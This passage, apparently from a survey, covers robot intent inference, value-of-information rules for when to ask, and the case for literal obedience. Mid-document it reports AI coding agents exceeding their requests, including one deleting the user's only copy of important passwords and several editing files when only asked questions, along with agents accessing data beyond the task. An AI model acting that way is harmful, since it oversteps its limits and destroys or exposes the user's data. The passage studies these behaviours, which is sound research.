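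One remedy is to carry out only the first few movements before planning again. Xu and colleagues also developed an alternative called steering. The robot generates several sequences of movements, favours those that keep it near the places where it waited during the demonstrations, and adjusts its position towards the nearest of those places. In a small test with a person who sat still for five minutes, the robot set off too early seven times on average without steering and never with it. But steering slowed its reaction to a real signal from about 0.29 to 0.40 seconds.

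Sixteen people then assembled a radio with two versions of the robot. One replanned after every 4 movements, and the other used steering and replanned after every 12. People finished faster with the steered robot and had to reset it less often, and 11 of the 16 preferred it. But the steered robot made more small mistakes, such as having to grasp an object twice, and bumped into people's hands 8 times, while the other version did so once. Nearly all of the 8 collisions happened where steering was inactive, so Xu and colleagues blame the longer gap between plans, which made the robot slower to notice that a hand had moved.

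## When should a robot ask instead of guessing?

When the woman by the box says "Could you pass that from the sofa?", the robot could simply reply, "The book?" But a question takes her attention away from her packing, and a robot that checked every request would soon be more trouble than it was worth. Asking makes sense when the answer would save more than the interruption costs:

expected loss from guessing now − expected loss remaining after the answer > cost of asking

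Suppose bringing the wrong object incurs a loss of 10 and asking a question incurs a loss of 1. Suppose also that the person always answers clearly and correctly, so there is no further loss after the answer. The expected loss from guessing is then 10 times the probability that the robot's best guess is wrong.

| What the robot uses | Probability of the sofa book | Expected loss from guessing | Better choice |
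|---|---|---|---|
| Literal words only | 0.50 | 5.0 | ask |
| Words and word choice | 0.66 | 3.4 | ask |
| Actions and literal words | 0.92 | 0.8 | guess |
| Actions, words and word choice | 0.96 | 0.4 | guess |

With these costs, the robot should ask whenever its best guess has a probability below 0.90. A robot that has just come into the room should therefore ask, while one that has watched her pack three books should fetch the book without asking.

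Whether the robot should ask depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the penalty for choosing the wrong object is 30 instead of 10, the expected loss at 0.96 confidence is 1.2, and the robot should ask even after watching her. If she can easily correct the mistake by saying "No, the book", the penalty might be only 2. Even a fifty-fifty guess then has an expected loss of 1, so asking is never better than guessing.

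The robot may also be able to delay the decision. The book and the coat are both on the sofa, so it can head there right away and keep watching her on the way. If it still isn't sure when it gets there, it can ask.

### Uncertainty that makes no difference

Decision theorists call the saving on the left side of the rule the value of information. Many systems use a simpler test and ask until their uncertainty falls below some threshold, which can lead to pointless questions. Suppose the robot is sure the woman wants the book but can't tell whether she is moving house or giving her books to charity. Asking would remove a lot of uncertainty about her goal, but the robot would hand her the same book either way.

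*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, an assistant that estimates the value of information directly. A language model proposes several things the user might want and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates how a user with each intention might answer a question, and estimates how much better its next action would be after each answer. Unlike CLIPS, it checks whether this improvement outweighs the burden of asking, and asks only if it does.

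In simulated cooking tasks where the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences when it had other users' preferences as examples. A system trained to ask questions in these tasks satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as a system that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions.

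A second test used ambiguous factual questions, where the user could sometimes correct a wrong answer. REVOIR asked less when corrections were possible, and it needed fewer clarifications in total than the other methods, counting both questions and corrections. The same effect appears in the sofa example, where the user can easily say "No, the book."

Language models played the users in both tests, and real people may be less patient or less clear. In the cooking tasks, REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before starting work, so it hasn't yet shown that it can choose a good moment to interrupt someone halfway through a job.

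### BALI: watching, listening and asking

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* describes a robot helper, BALI, that takes turns with a person in a kitchen. The person states a loose preference, such as "I want something sweet and healthy", and starts cooking. BALI has no fixed list of dishes. At each turn, it works through four steps:

1. It sums up the person's preferences and the actions so far in one sentence.
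2. A language model proposes dishes that would fit, scores them, and drops any that no longer make sense.
3. For each action the robot could take, a language model scores how strongly each dish and each stated preference favours it. Oatmeal favours fetching oats, for example, and "healthy" favours fruit over chocolate chips.
4. The robot looks a few turns ahead, alternating its own moves with the person's. It adds up the scores along each sequence and carries out the first action of the best one.

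After the second step, BALI can ask a question if

uncertainty about the dish > interruption cost × log(number of plausible dishes)

The uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*. It is 0 when one dish is certain and reaches its maximum, log(number of dishes), when all are equally likely. The rule compares the penalty for interrupting with the uncertainty as a fraction of this maximum. The penalty is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which spaces the questions out.

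BALI's rule can make the robot ask when guessing would be better, a weakness that REVOIR avoids. After three books and the sofa request, the robot gives "box the books" a probability of 0.87 and "pack books and clothes" 0.13, which is about 56% of the maximum uncertainty. With an interruption cost of 0.5, BALI's rule would have the robot ask about her goal, even though the sofa book is by far the most likely object overall and the expected loss from fetching it is only 0.4, less than the interruption cost.

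BALI picks the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. For example, "Should the dish be warm or chilled?" would separate oatmeal from a parfait. To simplify the calculation, BALI treats every possible answer as equally likely, which can favour the wrong question. Suppose there are ten equally likely dishes and nine are warm. Under BALI's assumption, asking "warm or chilled?" would leave 1.6 bits of uncertainty on average, less than the 2.3 bits left by a question that splits the dishes into two groups of five. But the answer will be "warm" nine times out of ten, so the true average is 2.9 bits, and the question that splits the dishes evenly is better.

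The main test had 967 simulated runs and used 30 recipes, which averaged 22.7 steps. The table shows how many wrong steps the robot took per run and how often the right dish was at or near the top of its list.

| Method | Mistakes per run | Right dish ranked first | Right dish in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only, small model | 13.1 | 56% | 87% |
| Language only, larger model | 11.4 | 45% | 75% |
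| Actions only | 11.8 | 50% | 87% |
| Language and actions (BALI) | 4.9 | 58% | 98% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.1 | 75% | 99% |
| BALI with questions, larger model | 3.1 | 79% | 99% |

Combining language and actions cut mistakes by more than half, but it hardly changed how often the robot ranked the right dish first. The language-only robots also chose each action without looking ahead, so some of the improvement probably comes from BALI's planning rather than the extra evidence.

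The effect of asking is easier to isolate. BALI asked an average of 1.94 questions per run, and the right dish came first much more often. Assuming the 4.9 mistakes without questions also come from the small model, asking prevented 0.8 mistakes per run. The questions were therefore worth asking only if a mistake is at least 2.4 times as bad as a question. In the sofa example, a mistake is 10 times as bad, so they would easily be worth asking.

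When the robot could ask questions, its last wrong guess reportedly came only 6% to 7% of the way through a run, which seems inconsistent with the table. If that's right, the robot should have ranked the right dish first more than 90% of the time, not 75% to 79%. The count of mistakes doesn't depend on either figure.

BALI's advantage was much smaller when the robot had the full list of 30 recipes. BALI made 1.9 mistakes per run without asking questions and 1.6 with questions, compared with 2.1 for a planner that used actions alone.

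Three people from the research group, none of whom had worked on the project, also cooked with a real robot arm and mock ingredients. In one trial, a person asked for "something healthy" and fetched vegetables that fitted several dishes. The robot asked whether she would use the pan or the bowl, and she answered "The bowl", which pointed to a salad. The robot still made one mistake afterwards, pouring oil into the bowl.

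The participants said aloud what they were doing, so the robot didn't have to recognise their actions from video. The robot also took 12 to 14 seconds to work out each step, long enough that a woman who had asked for a book would probably have fetched it herself.

### Letting the next move answer the question

A robot can sometimes get the same information without asking. Ghose and colleagues, whose proposal to steer people towards revealing choices came up earlier, call such choices critical decision points. These are situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. For a situation *s*, the robot adds up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

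M(*s*) = sum over pairs of goals of D(next action under one goal, next action under the other)

D measures how different two sets of probabilities are. A situation counts as a critical decision point if M is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose the woman has only books within reach. She will pick a book whether or not she also wants to pack clothes, so the robot learns nothing from her choice. D, the difference between the probabilities that she picks a book under the two goals, is 0. If the coat is also within reach, she picks a book with probability 0.95 under "box the books" and 0.5 under "pack books and clothes", so D is 0.45. The robot could therefore carry both the book and the coat over from the sofa and see which one she takes.

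In the cooking version, the robot looks four moves ahead and balances two aims. It prefers actions that would be useful for many dishes, and it tries to create situations where the person's next move will be informative. For instance, if the ingredients on the counter suit both a stew and a salad, the robot fetches the remaining shared ingredients but doesn't start filling the pan or the bowl. The person then puts the kale in one or the other, which shows which dish she is making.

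In simulation, this robot added an average of 0.7 steps to recipes of about 18.7 steps. A robot that tried only to learn as much as possible about the goal added 7.0, and one that updated its beliefs without steering the person added 11.0. Those gaps probably overstate the benefit in a real kitchen, because the simulated people never made mistakes or changed their minds, and the robot's goal predictor had trained on 300,000 action sequences for the same 30 recipes. The only tests with a real robot were two case studies in which one of the researchers was the cook. The robot added one step in the first and three in the second, compared with seven to ten for the other methods.

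A robot can find out which dish a person is making by taking the steps that many dishes share and leaving her the ones that reveal her goal. If she doesn't know that the robot has arranged this, she can't easily keep her goal private, as she could by declining to answer a question.

That matters little if the robot is only finding out that someone plans to make a salad. But Ghose and colleagues also tested the method in a game of hide-and-seek, where a hider controlled by a researcher was trying to conceal a goal. The robot drove the hider towards places where the next turn would reveal the planned route, then moved out of sight to watch. It caught the hider in an average of 27 time steps, while two other strategies took 24 and 39 steps longer. The limitations that Ghose and colleagues list are technical, such as the assumption that people act rationally, and don't include whether people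 would accept being steered. A household robot should probably use the method only where the person would be happy to have it explained.

### Asking when several options survive

Both BALI and the sofa calculation need trustworthy probabilities. Ren, Dixit and colleagues used conformal prediction in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) to get a guarantee from a language model whose confidence might be unreliable. Later work still builds on their system, KnowNo.

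In KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each of the five a probability. The robot keeps every option with a probability at or above a threshold, which is set using practice examples with known answers. Suppose there are 99 examples and the designer wants the right option to be kept at least 90% of the time. The threshold is then the tenth-lowest probability that the model gave to a right answer. If only one option remains, the robot goes ahead with it. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

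With a threshold of 0.10, a robot that assigned probabilities of 0.66 to the book and 0.34 to the coat would keep both as options and ask which one the person meant. If the probabilities were 0.96 and 0.04, it would keep only the book and fetch it.

If the person always answers correctly, the robot succeeds at least as often as the designer specified. This holds even when the model's confidence is badly calibrated, but the robot then asks more questions, because the threshold drops when the model often gives right answers a low probability. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with. *AmbiK* reports that KnowNo still asked for help in 80% of tasks when rerun with GPT-3.5 on one of its original task sets.

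The guarantee applies only to situations like the practice examples, and it treats all mistakes alike. Ren and colleagues describe a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. Microwaving the metal bowl could start a fire, while bringing someone the wrong book is a small nuisance, but each counts as one failure. The rule based on expected loss would make the robot ask much more readily about the bowl.

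KnowNo also assumes that the robot can carry out whichever option the person picks. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) dropped that assumption in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their robot arm generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and has a vision-language model describe them. Conformal prediction then narrows these results, plus the option "none of the above", to those that might be what the person wants. If only one result remains, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks. If only "none of the above" remains, a question wouldn't help, so the robot asks the person to take over the controls and show it what to do.

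The model was overconfident when all ten movements led to the same result. If a user asked for a block to be put in the hole on "my dominant-hand side" and the robot had generated only movements to the right, the model tended to accept the right-hand hole and ignore the possibility that the user was left-handed. Yuan and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model first list the possible intentions and their probabilities, then judge each result under each intention.

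In a task where a robot put a cup in one of two bins, checking the movements without calibration raised the success rate by 45 percentage points for clear instructions but only 15 for ambiguous ones. Asking questions added another 15 points for ambiguous instructions. This is the right kind of evidence because a real robot had to act on the answers, but with 20 ambiguous trials, the gain from asking was only three more successes.

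### Asking at the right times

A robot can ask often and still ask at the wrong times. *AmbiK*, which has 1,000 pairs of instructions in its June 2025 version, tests for this by sorting the ambiguous instructions into three groups. In 42% of the pairs, the answer depends on the person's taste, such as which mug to use for coffee, and the robot should ask. In another 42.5%, common sense should be enough, and a question such as whether to toast bread in the toaster would be annoying. The remaining 15.5% involve safety, where an obvious question is less annoying.

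The benchmark compares KnowNo, two other conformal methods, a robot that never asks, and a simple method in which the model labels its own answer "certain" or "uncertain". Most either asked nearly every time or hardly ever, whatever the type of ambiguity. The conformal methods should keep more options for the ambiguous instruction in a pair than for the clear one, but the best did so in 44% of pairs, and with GPT-4 none did so in more than 20%. The simple method often captured the intended action better than the conformal ones, apparently because the models gave their first choice far too much probability.

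GPT-4 and the small Llama models in that comparison are long out of date, but newer models have had similar trouble. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, paired photographs with 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out as given. Some were ambiguous, and others were impossible or referred to objects that weren't there. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did best without special prompting, held back on 39.0% of them. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model designed for planning robot actions, held back on only 16.5%, but better prompting raised its rate to 93.6%.

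The low scores show that these models acted too readily by default. The 93.6% is harder to interpret, because a robot that refused every instruction would score 100%. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test for software agents, addresses this by pairing cases where the agent should hold back with similar ones where it should act. In *CLEAT* (2026), also on software agents, methods that asked about equally often when instructions were vague differed substantially in how well they judged whether a question was needed, which shows why both kinds of case matter. *AgentAbstain* also cites earlier work in which agents made up missing details instead of asking for them.

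More reasoning doesn't reliably help a robot decide when to ask. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests, models with more time to reason asked very few questions, apparently because they used the time to improve their answers. But Yuan and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made an older model label almost everything ambiguous, and with some methods the robot would have asked nearly every time.

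*AmbiK* and *The Yes-Man Syndrome* also judge each instruction without any history. Yeke and colleagues count "Move that over there" as a reason to hold back when no gesture or earlier conversation explains it, which is sensible for a robot that has seen only one photograph. The sofa request would count as ambiguous too, so a robot that learned to ask in all such cases would interrupt the woman even after watching her pack three books. A better test for a robot that works beside people would present the same request with and without her earlier actions, and check that the robot asks only when it hasn't seen them.

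### What a question costs, and what an answer is worth

People ask each other for clarification fairly rarely. *AmbiK* cites figures of about 4% in spontaneous conversation and 11% when one person is following another's instructions. A robot that asks much more often will probably be tiring to work with.

The systems above use rather crude measures of how much a question burdens the person. BALI's measure depends only on the time since its last question. In its question-answering tests, REVOIR penalized messages only for words beyond a certain length. Neither system accounts for what the person is doing, although a question is more of a nuisance to someone carrying an armful of books than to someone resting on the sofa.

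Her answer may also be ambiguous. If the robot asks "Which one?", she might say "the one on the left" without saying whose left, an omission that often misled readers in the experiment with coloured blocks. If the robot gives the sofa book a probability of 0.66, its expected loss from guessing is 3.4. Asking reduces that loss to 2.0 if the robot understands her answer correctly 80% of the time. The reduction of 1.4 is more than the loss of 1 from asking, so the robot should ask. At 70%, asking reduces the expected loss by only 0.4, to 3.0, so the robot should guess.

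Yuan and colleagues' robot uses an unclear answer to rewrite the instruction, then checks the options again, repeating this until only one is left. But each follow-up question interrupts the person again. If half of the woman's answers are unclear, the robot will need to ask an average of two questions to get a clear one. With a penalty of 1 per question, asking is then worthwhile only when the robot's best guess has a probability below 0.80, instead of 0.90.

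A well-chosen question makes a follow-up less likely. If the robot asks about the most likely object ("The book?"), the person only has to answer yes or no. "Which one?" requires her to think of a description that works from the robot's side of the room. With more than two candidates, a "no" doesn't settle which object she means, so the robot may do better to name two or three of them.

Sometimes watching a person for longer won't show the robot what she wants. At the hardest level of HandMeThat, the person wants an apple, but her goal and her instruction are consistent with any fruit. Unless the robot knows her tastes, it can either ask or bring whichever fruit is nearest. If she would be almost as happy with that fruit, the robot shouldn't bother her with a question.

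## When should a robot keep to the literal words?

A robot that ignored the three packed books would have to interrupt the woman to ask whether she meant the book or the coat. But she could predict its behaviour from her own words. If she said "the book on the sofa", it would bring that book, regardless of what she had been packing or what she did last week.

Anyone who heard her could also check whether the robot had done as she said. If the result was wrong, she could rephrase the order to get a different action. Responsibility would be fairly clear too. If a vase fell over while the robot carried out her order, she would be responsible because she chose the action, and if the robot did something else, whoever built it would be at fault. All of this is harder when the robot acts on an inferred goal. The object it brings may depend on a prior she has never seen and a glance she doesn't remember,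 and neither she nor the designer chose that action.

A robot that reads implicit cues may treat ordinary movements as commands. *Control Without Control* (2026) describes users of a feeding robot who felt they had to stay "unnaturally still" so that it wouldn't misjudge when they were ready for a bite. But the paper also provides some evidence against limiting robots to literal commands. In 11 of 15 relevant responses about the feeding robot, and 13 of 15 about a second system, people described feeling in control when the robot seemed to respond to their actions or state of mind. Some users of the second system, however, preferred a version that didn't adapt, because it was consistent.

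### Predictable and legible movement

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two easily confused properties of movement. A movement is predictable if it is what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer it from the movement. Their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

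Suppose the robot is fetching the book, which lies next to the coat. If it heads straight for the sofa, the woman can't tell halfway there which object it is after, but she can if it swings out towards the book's side. Say this detour makes the trip 0.5 units longer than necessary for the book and 2 units longer for the coat. If she reasons by inverse planning with β = 1, she gives the book a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.50. But someone who already knew the robot was fetching the book would consider the curved path only about 0.61 times as probable as the straight one.

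*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) measures predictability and legibility in a similar way. Its predictability score is the average log-probability of each step given the true goal. Its legibility score is the probability an observer would assign to the true goal during the movement, with more weight on the early part.

Anyone who heard the instruction can easily predict what a literal robot will do. Legible movement, which shows early where the robot is heading, matters more when the robot infers goals, because the person doesn't know what it inferred. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier work in which legible movement led people to give more informative feedback and feel safer. If the woman sees early that the robot is heading for the book, she can say "No, the coat" before it gets there. She still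 won't know why it chose the book, so she can't easily prevent the same mistake next time.

### The case against obedience

People sometimes give orders that don't serve them well, and a literal robot carries those out too. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analysed the harm this does. In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions, and the robot then chooses which to take. The two share a reward, a weighted sum of the action's features, but only the person knows the weights. She makes random mistakes, but gives better orders more often than worse ones.

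An obedient robot carries out every order. An inferring robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that looks best under its estimate. Milli and colleagues compare them by the

autonomy advantage = expected reward of the robot's action − expected reward of following the order

If the robot's model is right and it averages over all possible values of the weights, choosing its own action never gives a lower expected reward than obeying. This is because the robot picks the action with the highest expected reward given all the orders, and following the latest order is always one of its options. The best robot obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes.

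For example, suppose the woman tells the robot which of two boxes each book goes in. She wants heavy books in the small box so that she can lift it, but she names the wrong box one time in five. An obedient robot puts 80% of the heavy books in the right box. Suppose an inferring robot has heard eight orders to put heavy books in the small box and two to put them in the large one. If it initially considered both boxes equally likely, it now calculates that she is about 4,000 (4⁶) times as likely to want heavy books in the small box as in the large one. It therefore puts every heavy book in the small box, as she wants.

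In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the inferring robot's advantage grew as it learned, and its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that were right. People who made more mistakes gained more in the end, but the gains took longer to appear because their orders were weaker evidence of what they wanted.

### When the model of the person is wrong

The woman may also want library books in the large box, whatever their weight, so that she can return them. The robot records weight but has no way to represent who owns a book. If three in ten heavy books come from the library, she still asks for the small box for 62% of heavy books. The inferring robot therefore puts them all there and is right only 70% of the time, compared with 80% for the obedient robot. If only one in ten comes from the library, the inferring robot is right 90% of the time and does better than the obedient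 one. In this example, the missing feature makes the inferring robot less accurate than the obedient one when more than 20% of heavy books come from the library, because she gives the wrong order 20% of the time.

More experience doesn't help, because each correct order for a library book looks like another slip. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features also disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the obedient one, so including too many features is safer than including too few.

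They also suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether the preferences it would infer from each order alone would lead it to carry out that order. If they often wouldn't, the robot probably lacks a feature, and it goes on obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The test wouldn't detect the missing feature in the library books example, though, because with only two boxes, some preference always explains a single order.

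Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience. The orders in their model are never ambiguous, so the result is about overriding clear instructions. It applies less to the sofa request, where the words don't specify a single action.

### Confident in the wrong goal

A missing goal can mislead a robot even when it only has to interpret an ambiguous request. Suppose the woman is packing things to give away, including the coat but not the two remaining books. She packed the other books first because they are heavy. She now asks for "that from the sofa" and means the coat. The robot considers only two goals, "box the books" and "pack books and clothes", and neither is hers.

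The table shows the probability it assigns to the sofa book, using the same numbers as before for her actions and choice of words. The last column adds the goal "give things away", with equal priors for all three goals. It assumes that someone with this goal is as likely to pack the books first as someone boxing only books, and would now want the coat.

| Books the robot has seen her pack | Two goals on the list | Three goals on the list |
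|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

When the robot considers only two goals, each book makes it more confident in the wrong answer. After six books, it expects a loss of only 0.07 from fetching the sofa book, given a penalty of 10 for the wrong object, so it doesn't ask. If the third goal were on its list, the choice would be close to 50-50 and the robot would ask.

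The robot also wouldn't detect the problem by looking for actions that fit none of its listed goals, because everything she does fits "box the books" very well. A literal robot would ask from the start, because the words fit both objects and it doesn't rely on a list of goals that could be incomplete.

### Three things a robot can do with a cue

How much this matters depends on whether the robot uses the cues to choose among meanings the words allow, to add steps nobody asked for, or to override what the person said.

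Choosing among readings is the easiest to defend. If the words fit both the coat and the book, fetching either is consistent with the instruction. Literal robots also did much worse than CLIPS in the maze and household tests. The main objection is that the robot hides the ambiguity. If the woman asks it to post "the blue folder" and there are two, she may not find out that it had to choose until the wrong one arrives.

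Some of the steps a robot adds are necessary, while others may be unwanted. Opening a drawer before putting juice in it is part of the job, because the robot can't carry out the instruction otherwise. The person in the maze didn't ask for the second red key, but would have been stuck without it. Fetching the book on the table as well might save the woman another request, or it might annoy her if she is keeping that book for the train.

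Overriding a person's literal words is the hardest choice to justify. Suppose a woman has had coffee on 199 of the last 200 mornings, and today she asks for tea because she is trying to give up coffee. If the robot assumes that she says "tea" by mistake on 1% of the mornings when she wants coffee, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.67 that she wants coffee. If it assumes a rate of 0.1%, the probability is only 0.17. The decision therefore depends on the slip rate, which the robot can hardly measure because few people ask for the wrong drink often enough. If she has to ask for tea again and the robot treats the second request as independent evidence, the probability of 0.67 falls to 0.02.

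A person who deliberately breaks a routine especially needs the robot to follow her words, because her past behaviour won't tell it about the change. The best argument for overriding an instruction is that people sometimes misspeak or ask for something dangerous. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people read short stories about unsafe commands and rated their trust in the robot on a seven-point scale. Robots that complied averaged 2.84, those that refused out of concern for people averaged 6.11, and those that refused and proposed something safer averaged 6.20. But the robots that refused only declined or made a suggestion, and none went ahead with a different action.

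Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust*, tested robots that disobeyed instructions. In four online experiments, participants told a robot which of several boxes to collect, and the boxes were worth different numbers of points. People generally trusted robots that disobeyed to get them a better result more than robots that disobeyed but got the same result as obeying would have, except when a robot disobeyed to avoid losses but did so unreliably. The points made it obvious which box was better, but a choice between coffee and tea has no such score.

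### How often assistants do more than they are told

The clearest measurements come from coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands on a user's computer. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 7,500 trials on 500 harmless tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder. The agent should delete two junk files, but the folder also holds the only copy of some important passwords. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything.

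Agents in three products that let them act freely exceeded the request in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. In OpenHands, which asks before continuing, they did so in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. Sonnet 4.6 exceeded the request in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, so the rules around a model can matter more than the model. Agents in OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, 74.8% compared with 69.9%, although its results leave out runs that timed out. People who rechecked a sample agreed with about three quarters of the violations that the automatic judge had flagged.

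Stating the limits also helped. In a smaller set of 76 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 3.9% of runs when the prompt said what the agent was allowed to do, and in 15.8% when it didn't. The size of this effect is uncertain, because for another model, GLM-4.6, the difference was 17.1 percentage points on these tasks but only 2.6 on a broader set.

People don't always welcome unrequested help. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 working adults to imagine preparing a client presentation. Those who read that ChatGPT stepped in unasked felt more threatened than those who read that they had asked for its help (an average rating of 2.70 compared with 2.37). In a second experiment with 571 people, the average threat rating was 2.47 for requested help, 2.84 when the AI produced a draft unasked and 2.93 when it offered first. The ratings for the unasked draft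 and the offer didn't differ significantly, so asking permission may not be enough to make unrequested help welcome. But a presentation reflects on a person's competence, and someone boxing books probably has less pride at stake.

Studies with robots are smaller. In *Initiative in Robot Assistance*, 18 people worked best with a robot that helped whenever it could, but preferred to control when it helped. Participants in *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025) seemed more open to unrequested help from a robot than from a person. With a human helper, 14 of 20 preferred to ask and 6 preferred the helper to step in, while with a robot, 11 liked asking and 11 liked the robot stepping in. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), pairs of people tried to get out of an escape room with a humanoid robot. Pairs whose robot spoke only when addressed succeeded somewhat more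 often (92.86%) than those whose robot took the initiative.

Who sets a robot's rules may affect people's sense of control more than whether the robot acts on its own. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 young adults to rate how much control they would feel over four household robots. In the fitted model, a robot they had taught scored 0.87 points lower on a five-point scale than one they steered by hand, while a robot that followed the manufacturer's program and sometimes did chores unasked scored 1.88 points lower. People wanted more control when the stakes were high, as in preparing a snack for a child with allergies. This suggests letting users decide which extra steps the robot may take, for instance by telling it once that it can always put dirty cups in the dishwasher.

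### Can cues narrow an instruction but never cancel it?

A robot can keep most of the benefits of inference by letting cues narrow an instruction but never cancel it. It first works out which actions the words allow, then uses cues only to choose among them. If someone asks for tea, the robot brings tea whatever the cues suggest, and if they ask for the book from the sofa, it never brings the one on the table.

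The rule doesn't prevent every mistake. The woman who is giving things away would still get the wrong object, because the book on the sofa fits her words. But once she says "No, the coat", only the coat fits, and the robot has to bring it however confident it was about the book. One of the main advantages of a literal robot is that people can always correct it by rephrasing.

It can be hard to tell which actions an instruction allows. Taken literally, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" is a question about the robot's abilities, and "Yes" would be a complete answer. A robot has to recognise it as a request without treating every question as one. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested this by having a simulated user continue 100 real coding sessions with only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 edited files anyway in 31 of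 the 100, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked why the agent had chosen a certain design, and Kimi K3 agreed with the criticism and changed three files. A human checker agreed with the automatic judge in 7 of 10 cases. The other three involved edits only to comments or documents, which the checker hadn't counted.

Earlier examples reveal other gaps in the rule:

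- If the robot has swapped the woman's mug for another while she was away, "the mug on the table" describes the wrong one, and following her words exactly would be a mistake.
- The speech recogniser outputs "CD box" when the person said "cereal box". The rule should protect what she said, not the robot's transcript of it, so the robot may use cues to correct its own hearing.
- She tells the robot to microwave a metal bowl. It shouldn't, whatever the words allow.
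- She asks for one red key and needs two. The rule says nothing about additions.

A better version would let the robot choose freely among interpretations that fit the words, but have it speak up before doing anything outside them. It could tell the user that her mug is in the dishwasher, refuse to microwave the bowl and suggest the plastic one, or mention the second door. It could still add steps that the instruction requires, and any that she has approved in advance. This adds an extra exchange whenever the robot is right that she misspoke. It also assumes that waiting for an answer is safe, which it isn't if the robot is carrying one end of a wardrobe downstairs.

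### What the watching costs

The robot can use the three packed books as evidence only if it was watching the woman before she asked for anything. A robot that follows the literal words also needs a camera to find the sofa, but it can leave the camera off until someone speaks to it. A robot that infers intent has to keep observing in case something turns out to be relevant later.

For the sofa request, the benefit of having watched her pack is fairly small. With the same penalties as before, a robot that hasn't watched should ask, with a penalty of 1, while one that has can guess, with an expected penalty of 0.4. Watching therefore reduces the expected penalty by 0.6 per request, which is less than the penalty for one short question. It helps more when the person can't easily answer, for example because she has trouble speaking.

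This kind of observation can make people worry about their privacy. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) cites a study in which smart speakers that spoke up unprompted raised more privacy concerns, because participants worried about constant listening. In the study of reluctance to ask for help, participants wanted a light to show when the robot was active, no recording, and assurance that it wouldn't track their performance. Their worry about tracking is reasonable in a workplace, since a robot that can detect when someone is struggling with a task can also report to the employer who struggles most.

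Robots may also look at more than a task requires. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes taking actions beyond the task from accessing data beyond it, as when a software agent reads someone's bank activity to help with a travel budget. A household robot might similarly search the woman's bag to see whether she has other books to pack. She might never notice, because nothing would be out of place afterwards.

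The woman at least gets some help in return. A visitor, a child or a colleague at the next desk gets no help and may not know that the robot is gathering evidence. Camera glasses like those in the gaze experiments record whoever the wearer looks at, and a robot that follows someone to see which room she enters will film the other people there. Her consent to being recorded doesn't cover these people.

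A designer can reduce the privacy risk by processing the video on the robot and keeping only what the inference needs, such as the note "three books packed, no clothes," which shows nobody's face. This works less well for habits, because the summary itself is private. A record of when someone has coffee each morning also shows which mornings she wasn't at home.
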